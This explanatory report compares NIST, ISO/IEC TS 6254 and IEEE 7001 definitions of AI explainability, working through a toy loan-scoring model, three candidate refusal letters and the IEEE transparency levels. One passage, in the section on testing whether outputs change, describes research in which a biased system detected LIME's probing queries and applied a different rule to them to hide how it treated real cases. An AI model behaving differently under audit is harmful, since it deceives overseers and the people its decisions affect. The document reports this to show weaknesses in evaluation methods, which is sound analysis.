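# How NIST, ISO/IEC and the IEEE define AI explainability, and how their documents enter law

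## The standards bodies, their documents and the basic terms

Explainability is, broadly, how much people can learn about why an AI system behaves as it does. It matters most when a system helps decide something about a person, such as a diagnosis, a jail sentence or a loan. Three standards bodies have written influential definitions: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a joint committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC, and the standards arm of the IEEE, an association of engineers. Their definitions differ, so a bank's explanation for refusing a loan can satisfy one document but not another.

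### Who writes the documents and who approves them

NIST is a metrology (measurement) institute within the US Department of Commerce. An executive order of February 2019 directed it to plan for technical standards that would reflect federal priorities for AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020). Its work on explainability began with a draft, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), which it offered to start a conversation about what people should expect of machines that make decisions. NIST took public comments until 15 October 2020 and held a three-day workshop the following January. It published the final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), in September 2021. All seven authors worked in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Outsiders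 could comment on the text but not vote on it, and NIST published it on its own authority.

Countries vote at ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) through their national standards bodies, which are the members of both organisations. The two share a technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) deals with AI. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and another 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

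Under the first part of the current *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the countries active in a committee appoint experts to its working groups. These experts draft the texts in a personal capacity, not as delegates. The committee's chair then judges whether the active countries have reached consensus on the draft. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft.

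For a full International Standard, every national body then has twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count. If the committee wants technical changes after that, it normally has to hold another vote. A Technical Specification needs only one eight-week ballot and a two-thirds majority of the committee's active members who vote. The main ISO/IEC document on explainability, TS 6254, is a Technical Specification. SC 42's working group 3 prepared it, and ISO and the IEC published it in September 2025, before the current edition of the rules appeared.

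The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) also uses working groups, but countries have no special role in them. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires a Standards Committee to supervise each project and ask the IEEE SA Standards Board to authorise it. The committee must later submit a complete and technically accurate draft to the board, according to the style manual (IEEE SA, 2021), and the board gives final approval.

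The relevant IEEE document is IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Transparency means giving the people concerned with a system appropriate information about it. The standard grew out of an ethics initiative that the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) launched in 2016. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, three IEEE societies sponsored it, those for vehicular technology, intelligent transportation systems, and robotics and automation. The standard is not limited to vehicles and robots. *IEEE P7001*, a 2021 paper on the draft by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, lists loan recommendation systems among the software it covers. Thirteen people wrote the paper, most of them from universities and one from Synchrony Financial, a consumer lender.

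### What force each document has

A NIST interagency report is research. Phillips and colleagues propose their principles, expect them to change with further comment, and accept that some AI systems may not need explanations. They also describe the principles as a roadmap for future measurement, so they are not yet a test that a product can pass or fail.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST asked the public for information to help develop it in July 2021 and first published it in January 2023.

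The International Standard is the highest grade of ISO and IEC publication. A committee can choose a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing, or when a draft standard has failed to win enough votes. ISO publishes these specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, and they may later become International Standards. ISO and the IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report is purely informative.

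The rules allow a Technical Specification to contain requirements, but TS 6254 has a more modest scope. It describes methods for achieving explainability and gives guidance on where they apply. In the introduction, ISO/IEC (2025) complain of a "certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and offer practical help to organisations facing legal requirements, whichever of the competing terms a law uses.

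IEEE 7001 is the most demanding of the four in form. Winfield and colleagues divide standards into those that offer guidelines and those that set requirements, and they put theirs in the second group. A requirement is a provision a system must meet before anyone can claim it conforms. The IEEE marks requirements with "shall", recommendations with "should" and permissions with "may". IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* also separates normative text, which defines conformity, from informative text, which only helps the reader.

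Even "shall" is conditional, since it states what someone must do *in order to conform*. A bank that never claims to follow IEEE 7001 does not have to meet its requirements. None of the documents binds anyone until a legislature refers to it in a law, a customer writes it into a contract, or a regulator insists on it. But some laws directly impose a duty to give reasons. Phillips and colleagues cite two, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the EU's data protection regulation, as part of the reason for building explainable systems.

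### The main documents, 2020 to 2026

NIST's *AI Research* (2020), a project page that the agency no longer updates, gives the dates of the two 2021 NIST reports, and ISO (2025) gives the date of TS 6254. Two catalogues give different dates for IEEE 7001. GlobalSpec's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists 8 December 2021, while AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists 4 March 2022. The year in the standard's full number, IEEE 7001-2021, fits the earlier date.

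| Date | Document | Body | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draft | NIST | Research, open for comment |
| April 2021 | *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* | NIST | Research |
| September 2021 | *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, final | NIST | Research |
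| December 2021 | IEEE 7001-2021, transparency of autonomous systems | IEEE SA | Standard with requirements |
| 2022 | ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terminology | SC 42 | International Standard |
| January 2023 | AI RMF | NIST | Voluntary guidance |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | SC 42 | International Standard |
| 2025 | ISO/IEC 12792, transparency taxonomy | SC 42 | International Standard |
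| September 2025 | ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability and interpretability | SC 42 | Technical Specification |
| 2026 | EN 18286, quality management for the EU AI Act | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standard |

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, in the last row, is SC 42's European counterpart and writes standards mainly to support EU legislation. The SC 42 documents also depend on one another. For instance, the definitions of "stakeholder" and "transparency" in TS 6254 come from ISO/IEC 22989, so a reader needs both documents.

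Anyone can download the NIST reports for free, and the IEEE makes 7001 free to read, but TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs. Under the 2026 rules, the first edition of an ISO/IEC specification comes up for review within five years, while the IEEE can move a standard to inactive status if no revision is complete ten years after the board approved it.

### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses a small model to decide on loans. The model has three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into a score:

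score = 0.4 × income + 0.2 × credit history − 0.6 × debt

The bank approves the loan if the score is 0.15 or more.

One applicant has 0.5 on all three inputs. Income adds 0.20 to the score and credit history adds 0.10, but debt subtracts 0.30. The score is 0, and the bank refuses the loan.

If the applicant halved the debt from 0.5 to 0.25, the debt would subtract only 0.15 and the score would be 0.15, enough for approval. Raising income from 0.5 to 0.875 with everything else unchanged would also be enough. A better credit history alone would not be enough, because even a perfect 1 would bring the score only to 0.10.

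### Kinds of explanation

The formula is a model that people can read directly. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable because the model is the explanation. They give decision trees and regression models as common examples. ISO and the IEC call this property "intrinsic interpretability". In the March 2025 draft of TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) caution that access to a model's contents is not enough, since usually no one can understand a structure of millions of parameters.

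Researchers disagree about whether keeping a model simple enough to read makes it less accurate. Some hold that it does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues discuss, argues that in many cases it does not, and that people should avoid using an unreadable model for high-stakes decisions unless no readable one can match its accuracy.

A *global* explanation describes how a model reaches its decisions in general, and a *local* explanation describes how it reached a particular one. For the loan model, the three weights (0.4, 0.2 and −0.6) are a global explanation, and the three amounts for this applicant (0.20, 0.10 and −0.30) are a local one. Phillips and colleagues also count an explanation of a group of decisions as local, whereas the ISO/IEC draft limits the term to explanations of a single prediction.

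A *post hoc* explanation comes from analysing a model after training, often with separate software. The analyst may not need to see inside the model if they can choose its inputs and see its outputs. Suppose the bank bought its model from a supplier and sees only the scores. An analyst could raise the debt input by 0.1 and watch the score fall by 0.06, then do the same with income and watch it rise by 0.04. If the analyst already knows that the model is a simple weighted sum, four well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole formula (three weights and a constant, which is zero here). Most models that need this treatment are far more complicated. For those, a global post hoc explanation is typically a simpler model that approximates the original, well or badly.

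People often call such a model a "black box", but the phrase has two meanings, which the ISO/IEC draft names separately. A *closed box* is a model from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is one that lacks intrinsic interpretability, no matter who examines it. The supplier's loan model would be closed to the bank but not opaque, because anyone who had the formula could work through it by hand. A large neural network with freely downloadable parameters is opaque but not closed.

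### Three letters to the applicant

The applicant asks the bank why it refused the loan. Its staff draft three possible answers.

- **Explanation A:** "Your debt was too high."
- **Explanation B:** "You have been in your job under a year." This is true of the applicant, and the bank's rulebook accepts it as grounds for refusal. But time in a job is not one of the model's three inputs, so the model never received it.
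- **Explanation C:** the bare formula, with its three weights and the threshold of 0.15, and not a word of commentary. An engineer at the bank can read it. The applicant cannot.

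## What each body means by explainability

NIST defines explainability in terms of how a system works, ISO and the IEC in terms of the reasons for what it does, and the IEEE in terms of how much a non-expert can find out about it. How explainable the bank's three letters are depends on which definition is used.

### NIST: mechanism and meaning

NIST defines both explainability and interpretability in section 3.5 of the AI RMF, which is online as part of *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability refers to the meaning of a system's output in the context of the system's purpose.

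NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. In the loan case, the model gave the applicant a score of 0 and the bank, whose threshold is 0.15, refused the loan (what happened). The model added 0.20 for income and 0.10 for credit history, then subtracted 0.30 for debt (how). The applicant's debt looks too heavy for the bank to lend safely (why).

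"Why" is the least settled of these. Someone who asks why a machine did something usually wants a cause, and causes lie in the mechanism, which NIST has assigned to "how". NIST's practical advice makes the two even harder to separate. NIST suggests addressing risks to interpretability by describing "why an AI system made a particular prediction or recommendation", and a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms that suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. The sentence "the model took off 0.30 for your debt" would fit both descriptions.

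NIST also assumes that people perceive a system as risky because they cannot make sense of its output. That is sometimes true, but a loan applicant who fully understood the lender's formula could still object to the weight it puts on debt. A stronger argument for explainability is that staff can debug, monitor, document and audit an explainable system more easily.

Under section 3.5, explanation C (the bare formula) is the clearest case of explainability, because the formula is the mechanism. It adds nothing to interpretability until someone tells the applicant what the numbers mean. Explanation A ("Your debt was too high") tells the applicant what the refusal means but almost nothing about how the model works. Explanation B, about the applicant's time in a job, provides neither explainability nor interpretability, because it describes no part of the mechanism and is not why the system made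 its recommendation. It would also mislead the applicant, since someone who stayed in the job for another year and applied again with the same finances would score 0 again.

NIST may change this wording. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That list did not include explainability. In August 2026 NIST still had a notice above its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) saying that a revision was in progress, and as of July section 3.5 still had its 2023 wording. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, still listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026.

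### The psychology behind NIST's split

NIST took the distinction between explainability and interpretability from one of its own research reports, Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which section 3.5 cites. The report argues that computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably, but that the words refer to different things in a person's mind. An explanation describes the process that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning for a decision the person has to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

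The argument rests on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and judgment. According to the theory, people store information both *verbatim*, for example as an exact percentage, and as *gists*, which are simple, meaningful distinctions such as "some risk" against "essentially no risk". They form the gists in parallel with the verbatim version rather than deriving them from it, and they prefer to decide using the least precise form that still distinguishes between the options. A more exact description of a model therefore does not necessarily help the reader understand what the result means.

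In one medical example, a model estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms and shows how their weights add up to that probability. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. Broniatowski notes that an experienced doctor might still prescribe them, based on the gist that it is better to be safe than sorry.

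Experts rely on gists more than novices do, at least within their own field. Suppose two programs sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, with equal numbers of each. The first is right 26.7% of the time and the second 52.4%. A novice would rank the second higher. An expert would see that the second is barely better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer of the first would make it right 73.3% of the time.

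People also differ in mathematical skill and in how much they enjoy mental effort, which affects how much they can use a detailed explanation. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability can apply to everyone, though one might be possible for a particular audience. Distinguishing explainability from interpretability would also let engineers write technical requirements separately from requirements about what users need to understand.

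Extensive evidence supports the general theory, but only preliminary data support extending it to explanations and interpretations of AI. In one early study that Broniatowski cites, a leading explanation algorithm did not help people find the right number, whereas a more accurate AI system did. In another experiment, a model with only a few inputs did not improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Both results are good reasons to doubt that more detail always helps, but they do not show that explainability and interpretability need separate requirements.

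The boundary between interpretation and explanation is also unclear in the report's main example, a rejected application to rent a home. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history. In the same example, a person asked for a causal explanation might reply that the landlord rejected the application because the applicant has no rental history, which is nearly the same statement. Explanation A can also be read as either an interpretation or an explanation, and so, probably, can much of what a bank would want to tell a customer.

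### ISO/IEC: reasons, whether or not the system used them

ISO and the IEC, by contrast, merged the terms "explainability" and "interpretability". *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (published as ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025) defines an AI system as explainable if it lets a particular group of people understand the reasons for its behaviour. A note adds that explainability methods can enable interpretations instead of producing explanations. The document uses "explainability" as an umbrella term because researchers discuss the same methods under the names "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency".

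The definition depends on what counts as a reason. The March 2025 draft, whose definition of explainability matches the published one, builds up to this in steps:

1. A *decision process* is the set of steps and criteria that the system uses to analyse an input and choose among the possible outcomes. The loan model multiplies three inputs by their weights, adds the results and compares the total with 0.15.
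2. A *cause* is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. The applicant's debt of 0.5 is one, and so is the weight of −0.6 that the model gives to debt. Even a missing step can be a cause, for instance if nothing in the system checks the debt figure for errors.
3. A *rationale* is information, or an analysis of it, on which the system bases its decisions. For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that affected the process. "Debt lowered the score by 0.30" is a rationale.
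4. A *justification* is information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose a given decision. It identifies relevant causes "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process".
5. An *explanation* is the result of expressing either a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand.
6. An *interpretation* is the result of a human understanding either one. The person may get there through an explanation or simply by observing the system.

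Explanation therefore means expressing a reason, and interpretation means grasping a reason that someone else has expressed. NIST distinguishes the two by content, using explanation for the system's mechanism and interpretation for the meaning of its output, so both words change meaning between the documents.

The fourth and fifth steps oddly allow an explanation to express a justification that the system never used, because ISO/IEC state in the draft's overview that reasons are "rationales or justifications". Explanation B is an example. Under the bank's rulebook, the applicant's short time in the job is sufficient to choose refusal over approval, and the applicant can understand it. The definition of a justification does not require the model to have received that fact.

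The draft's wording can be read to include B, even if the drafters did not have such a case in mind. It defines a cause as "any type of circumstance that can lead to a given decision", and the rulebook allows time in a job to lead to a refusal. A strict reader could object that B fails because a justification has to identify causes, and time in a job cannot lead *this* model to any decision.

Including justifications has some merit. With an opaque model, nobody may be able to establish what caused a decision, and a justification at least lets a person check whether the decision was defensible. But the aims of explainability listed in the draft's overview include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that the system decided "for the right reasons". B could do neither. It would direct everyone's attention to the applicant's job and so hide a faulty debt figure.

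The draft also defines *behavioural accuracy* as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. For this applicant, B matches perfectly, since it leads to a refusal and the bank refused. The mismatch would appear only if someone tried B on other applicants. An applicant with a new job, full marks for income and credit history, and no debt would score 0.6, so the model would approve the loan, but B would lead to a refusal.

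Explanation A meets the definition more easily, because it expresses a rationale. Whether C meets it depends on the audience. The bank's engineer can understand the reasons for a refusal from the formula, but the applicant cannot, and the definition requires only "a given human audience". The bank could therefore truthfully call its system explainable without mentioning that it meant explainable to its engineers.

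TS 6254 takes its definition of transparency from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines it as relevant stakeholders receiving appropriate information about the system. The notes to that definition give examples of appropriate information, such as a system's performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling methods. None of the examples is the reason for a particular decision. The notes also warn that disclosing the wrong things can breach security, privacy or confidentiality. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, adds a taxonomy so that organisations can classify transparency information in a common way. The TS 6254 definition of explainability, unlike its definition of transparency, cites no earlier standard.

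NIST's definition of transparency is slightly less demanding than ISO/IEC's. The AI RMF defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. A bank that posted a description of its model on an obscure web page would have made the information available, but it might not have communicated it to applicants, as ISO/IEC 22989 requires.

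### IEEE: honest information for non-experts

The IEEE's main concept is transparency, and explainability is part of it. Winfield and colleagues give the definitions from the 2021 draft of the standard. Transparency is the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making processes "are accessible to non-expert stakeholders".

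The restriction to non-experts follows from how the drafters grouped the people the standard is meant to benefit. They classed end users and the wider public as non-experts, and safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses as experts. A certifier may need source code and test data, which would be useless to most users, while a user may need an explanation of something obvious to an engineer. The drafters wanted one word for everything a system should provide to all these people and another for what it should provide to non-experts.

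The definition includes honesty to exclude false or deceptive information. Winfield and colleagues trace this concern to an earlier British set of principles for robotics, which held that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The condition about causes is there because people have to discover how and why autonomous systems go wrong. An accident investigator given a plausible reason that played no part in the accident would be worse off than one given no reason.

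The drafters mention designers because they regard an AI system as one part of a larger arrangement of people and technology. The system therefore does not have to produce the information itself, which can come from a manual or from records of development decisions. The drafters add that explaining a system's actions does not necessarily make them completely transparent.

Explanation A meets these conditions because it is true, debt was a cause of the refusal, and the applicant can understand it. It reveals very little of the decision-making process, but explainability here is a matter of extent. Explanation B does not even qualify as transparency. Time in a job was not a cause of the model's decision, so although the statement is true of the applicant, it is deceptive as an answer to "why did you refuse me?"

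C falls outside explainability because the applicant, a non-expert, cannot read it. It could still count as transparency for an expert witness in a lawsuit against the bank. The IEEE draft treats those who design and operate a system as users of the standard, not its beneficiaries, so whether the bank's own engineer can read C is irrelevant.

### The verdicts side by side

| Letter | NIST, AI RMF | ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | IEEE 7001 |
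|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Your debt was too high" | Interpretability, with little on mechanism | Explanation (a rationale) | Explainability |
| B: under a year in the job | Neither | Can count as an explanation (a justification) | Neither explainability nor transparency |
| C: the bare formula | Explainability, not interpretability | Explanation for the engineer, not for the applicant | Transparency for experts, not explainability |

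The IEEE column uses the definitions in the 2021 draft, and the ISO/IEC column relies on the March 2025 draft for the meanings of "rationale" and "justification".

### Conflicting terms, and the drafters' reply

Usage outside the standards bodies is no more consistent. IBM's *What is AI interpretability?* nearly reverses NIST's definitions. For IBM, interpretability lets users see a model's architecture, its inputs and how it combines them. Explainability provides justifications for the outputs, often after the model has made its predictions. Broniatowski reports that Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose form obeys certain constraints, for example so that they reflect what people know about the subject. Rudin calls a model "explainable" when someone has built a second model to explain it. By her definitions, a bank that uses a readable formula has an interpretable model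 and doesn't need a second one to explain it.

Broniatowski distinguishes two problems: people use one word for several concepts, and several words for one concept. Engineers have had the same trouble with other abstract qualities, such as flexibility and resilience. After two decades of research, they still find these hard to measure in a standard way, because so much depends on the setting and on what the people involved value.

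The meaning of "transparency" is just as unsettled. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey that found the term in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and they complain that each set has its own vague definition. An expert group advising the European Commission made explainability one of three elements of transparency, alongside traceability and communication. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, treats transparency as a way to understand and challenge the outcomes of decisions.

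Winfield and colleagues, who drafted the IEEE standard, doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, and they describe their definition of explainability as "workable". Because the standard is self-contained, it needs terms that an assessor can apply, whether or not anyone else uses them in the same way.

That is a fair defence of a single standard, but it is less useful to a bank that uses several. A supplier that promises the bank an "explainable" model could keep that promise under TS 6254 by sending B, or under the AI RMF by sending C. The applicant would learn nothing true about the refusal from B and would not understand C. A contract that uses the word therefore has to name the document that defines it and, for TS 6254, the audience as well.

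## How the documents judge an explanation

One of the bank's letters can meet a definition of an explanation without being a good one. NIST judges explanations by four principles. The IEEE scores a system from 0 to 5 for each group of people the system affects.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that are "intended or required to be explainable":

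- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced its output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers had in mind, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

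The explanation principle sets no standard of quality. Even a false or incomprehensible statement satisfies it, and so do all three of the bank's letters. Letter C, the bare formula, fails the meaningful principle for the applicant, though not for an engineer. An explanation could satisfy both principles and still be untrue, but the explanation accuracy principle excludes untrue explanations, including letter B.

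The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. B is wrong about how the model reached its answer, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

The knowledge limits principle covers when a system should decline to give an answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. It should reply that it found no bird if someone gives it a picture of an apple, and that it found a bird but cannot tell which kind if the picture is too blurred. The bank's formula has no such safeguard, so it would score an application from a business even if the bank had designed it only for households.

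More accurate explanations are often harder to understand. A neuroscientist would describe a new finding in full to a colleague but simplify it for an undergraduate. "Your debt was too high" is easy to understand, but it omits the 0.30 that income and credit history added to the score, and that a higher income would also have been enough. The formula is a complete explanation, but the applicant cannot read it.

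Phillips and colleagues accept this trade-off and let the measure of accuracy vary with the audience and purpose. A tornado warning, for instance, need not include the reasons for issuing it. This flexibility is sensible for tornado warnings, but it would also let a lender omit anything it preferred not to discuss and call the explanation simple. Phillips and colleagues also cite a stricter view from the researcher Adrian Weller, who thinks a faithful explanation should convey a true understanding "without hiding important details".

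### What changed after the draft

NIST lists more than fifty organisations and individuals that commented on the August 2020 draft, including Bank of America, the credit bureau TransUnion and the online lender Upstart. The final version is mostly more lenient than the draft.

The draft, excerpted in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, called for systems to give reasons for "all outputs". The final version allows reasons for either outputs or processes, so a bank could describe how it built its model instead of explaining a particular refusal. Explanations must now suit the intended audience rather than "individual users". The principles also apply only to systems that are meant or required to be explainable, so they cover a loan model only if the bank wants to explain it or the law requires it to.

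The draft let a system operate under the conditions it was designed for *or* when its confidence in its output was sufficiently high. The final version replaced "or" with "and", so a system must meet both requirements. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong output when the input is outside what it was designed for. If the bird program labelled the apple a robin with 99% confidence, the draft would have allowed it.

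According to Inside Global Tech, the draft also sorted explanations into five categories, such as those that benefit the user, help a regulator or help developers fix the system. The final version instead describes explanations by their purpose and style, though its abstract still refers to five categories.

### Can the reader predict the output?

Researchers often measure whether an explanation is meaningful by testing whether it helps a person predict what the system will do. In *forward simulation*, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts what the output would be if the input changed in a particular way.

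Suppose a researcher shows people explanation A and describes a second applicant with the same debt and credit history (0.5 each) but an income of 0.9. Many would probably predict a refusal, since the debt is just as high. But the score would be 0.36 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.16, and the bank would approve the loan. An engineer with the formula would predict the approval. Explanation A is therefore easy to understand but a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

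Other experiments measure whether explanations help people do a task. In one that Phillips and colleagues describe, researchers compared how accurately people spotted fake hotel reviews with and without explanations from a machine. Some researchers ask people to rate an explanation. Ratings are easy to collect, but they cannot show whether the explanation is accurate, since an applicant might find B satisfying.

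### Does the output change?

One way to test an explanation's accuracy is to remove the factor it cites and see whether the output changes. For image classifiers, researchers delete the pixels that the explanation marks as most important and measure how far the classifier's score drops. But the score might drop only because the classifier saw no images with missing pixels in training. Some researchers therefore retrain the classifier on images without those pixels before measuring its accuracy.

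In the loan model, setting debt to 0 raises the applicant's score from 0 to 0.30, so the bank would approve the loan and explanation A passes the removal test. Changing the time in the job from under a year to ten years leaves the score at 0, so explanation B fails.

The result depends on what replaces the missing factor. Compared with having no debt, this applicant's debt lowers the score by 0.30. Compared with a typical debt of, say, 0.45, it lowers the score by only 0.03, and the bank would also have refused an applicant with that typical debt and the same income and credit history. Phillips and colleagues do not choose a comparison or set a pass mark. In NIST's announcement of the draft, Phillips said he did not think anyone yet knew the right benchmarks.

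Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, have their own measure, the distance between the real input and the altered one. The refused applicant would have been approved with a cut in debt of at least 0.25 or a rise in income of at least 0.375. By this measure the explanation that cites debt is better because the change is smaller, although an applicant who expects a pay rise may prefer the one that cites income.

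A dishonest developer can defeat some of these methods. LIME, a popular explanation tool, queries a model on many slightly altered versions of an input. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased system detected these artificial queries and applied a different rule to them, which hid how it treated real cases. The removal test also relies on altered inputs, so a supplier that showed the bank only scores might defeat the test in the same way.

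For knowledge limits, Phillips and colleagues found so little work on evaluation that they did not discuss any.

### People do poorly too

Phillips and colleagues also applied the principles to people as a baseline and found that people meet them poorly. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone. Most types of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or confusing. Having to give reasons can also make some decisions worse.

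People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are poor at judging their own ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is correct.

Some people argue that machines need only be as good as humans, and others that they should be much better. A human loan officer might well offer explanation B in good faith. But there is good reason to expect more of the model, because anyone with access to it can rerun its decision with the debt removed, and nobody can do that with the officer's.

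### The IEEE's levels

The IEEE's method is based on what people can find out about a system. Winfield and colleagues describe a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from level 0, which means no transparency, to level 5, which means the most that anyone could achieve. Each level in between requires a particular property, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it.

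The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. They meant the higher levels to challenge designers, and some of them required techniques that were still being researched. The two scales below are the drafters' shortened 2021 versions for robots. A formal assessment requires the full wording of the published standard.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
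|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
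| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so level 3 includes everything in levels 1 and 2. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer can provide the simulation without the manual.

A bank could offer rough equivalents for its loan model. Applicants might get a leaflet of worked examples (level 1), a web page with sliders for income, credit history and debt (level 2), a reason for each decision (level 3), and an answer to "what if I paid off half my debt?" (level 4). An investigator with the formula could work out the reasons from a log of the three inputs. If the model were opaque, someone would first have to establish what the reasons were.

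### A toy bear

Winfield and colleagues assess the transparency of RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear. It connects to the internet, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and talks to a child through a chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment of physical, psychological and privacy harms found that the bear's batteries might overheat and that the child might come to believe the bear cared for them. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would make investigating an accident almost impossible. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added a log.

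| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data logging system |
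| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

The assessment is easy to check because each level depends on something an assessor can ask to see. But the entry for investigators looks incomplete. Their levels are cumulative, so level 2 also requires a recording of the bear's surroundings, while the outline mentions only the logging system. Recording a child's bedroom would also create a privacy problem. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy, and that some of RoboTED's explanations might reveal personal information about the child.

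### Is level 1 for one group enough?

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. In another example, a maker of hospital cleaning robots reaches level 1 for lawyers by holding an ISO 9001 certificate, which covers a company's quality management in general. Taken literally, the rule would let a lender with the same certificate call its loan model compliant, even if nobody could find out how the model made a decision.

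Winfield and colleagues reply that calling a system compliant, without saying more, would be misleading, and that the correct way to report the result is group by group, as in the table for RoboTED. The levels a system needs depend on the harm it could do, and Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing them through an ethical risk assessment, for example with the British standard BS 8611. The maker of the cleaning robot chooses level 3 for accident investigators and records that it goes no higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

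This reply is adequate for a buyer who reads the whole table. It is less adequate when a company simply labels its product "compliant", or when a company assesses its own risks and would have to pay for the higher levels. A customer can avoid both problems by specifying in the contract the level it wants for each group.

### Chatbots that give reasons

Phillips and colleagues also classify explanations by how much the person and the machine interact. A loan system that always prints its reason gives a *declarative* explanation. In a *one-way* interaction, the person can choose the question. In a *two-way* interaction, the machine can also ask the person questions. In 2021 they wrote that, to their knowledge, two-way interactions did not yet exist.

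Chatbots based on large language models now offer them routinely. They can also answer "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if…?", so RoboTED could today have both of these functions, which Winfield and colleagues described as beyond the state of the art in robotics.

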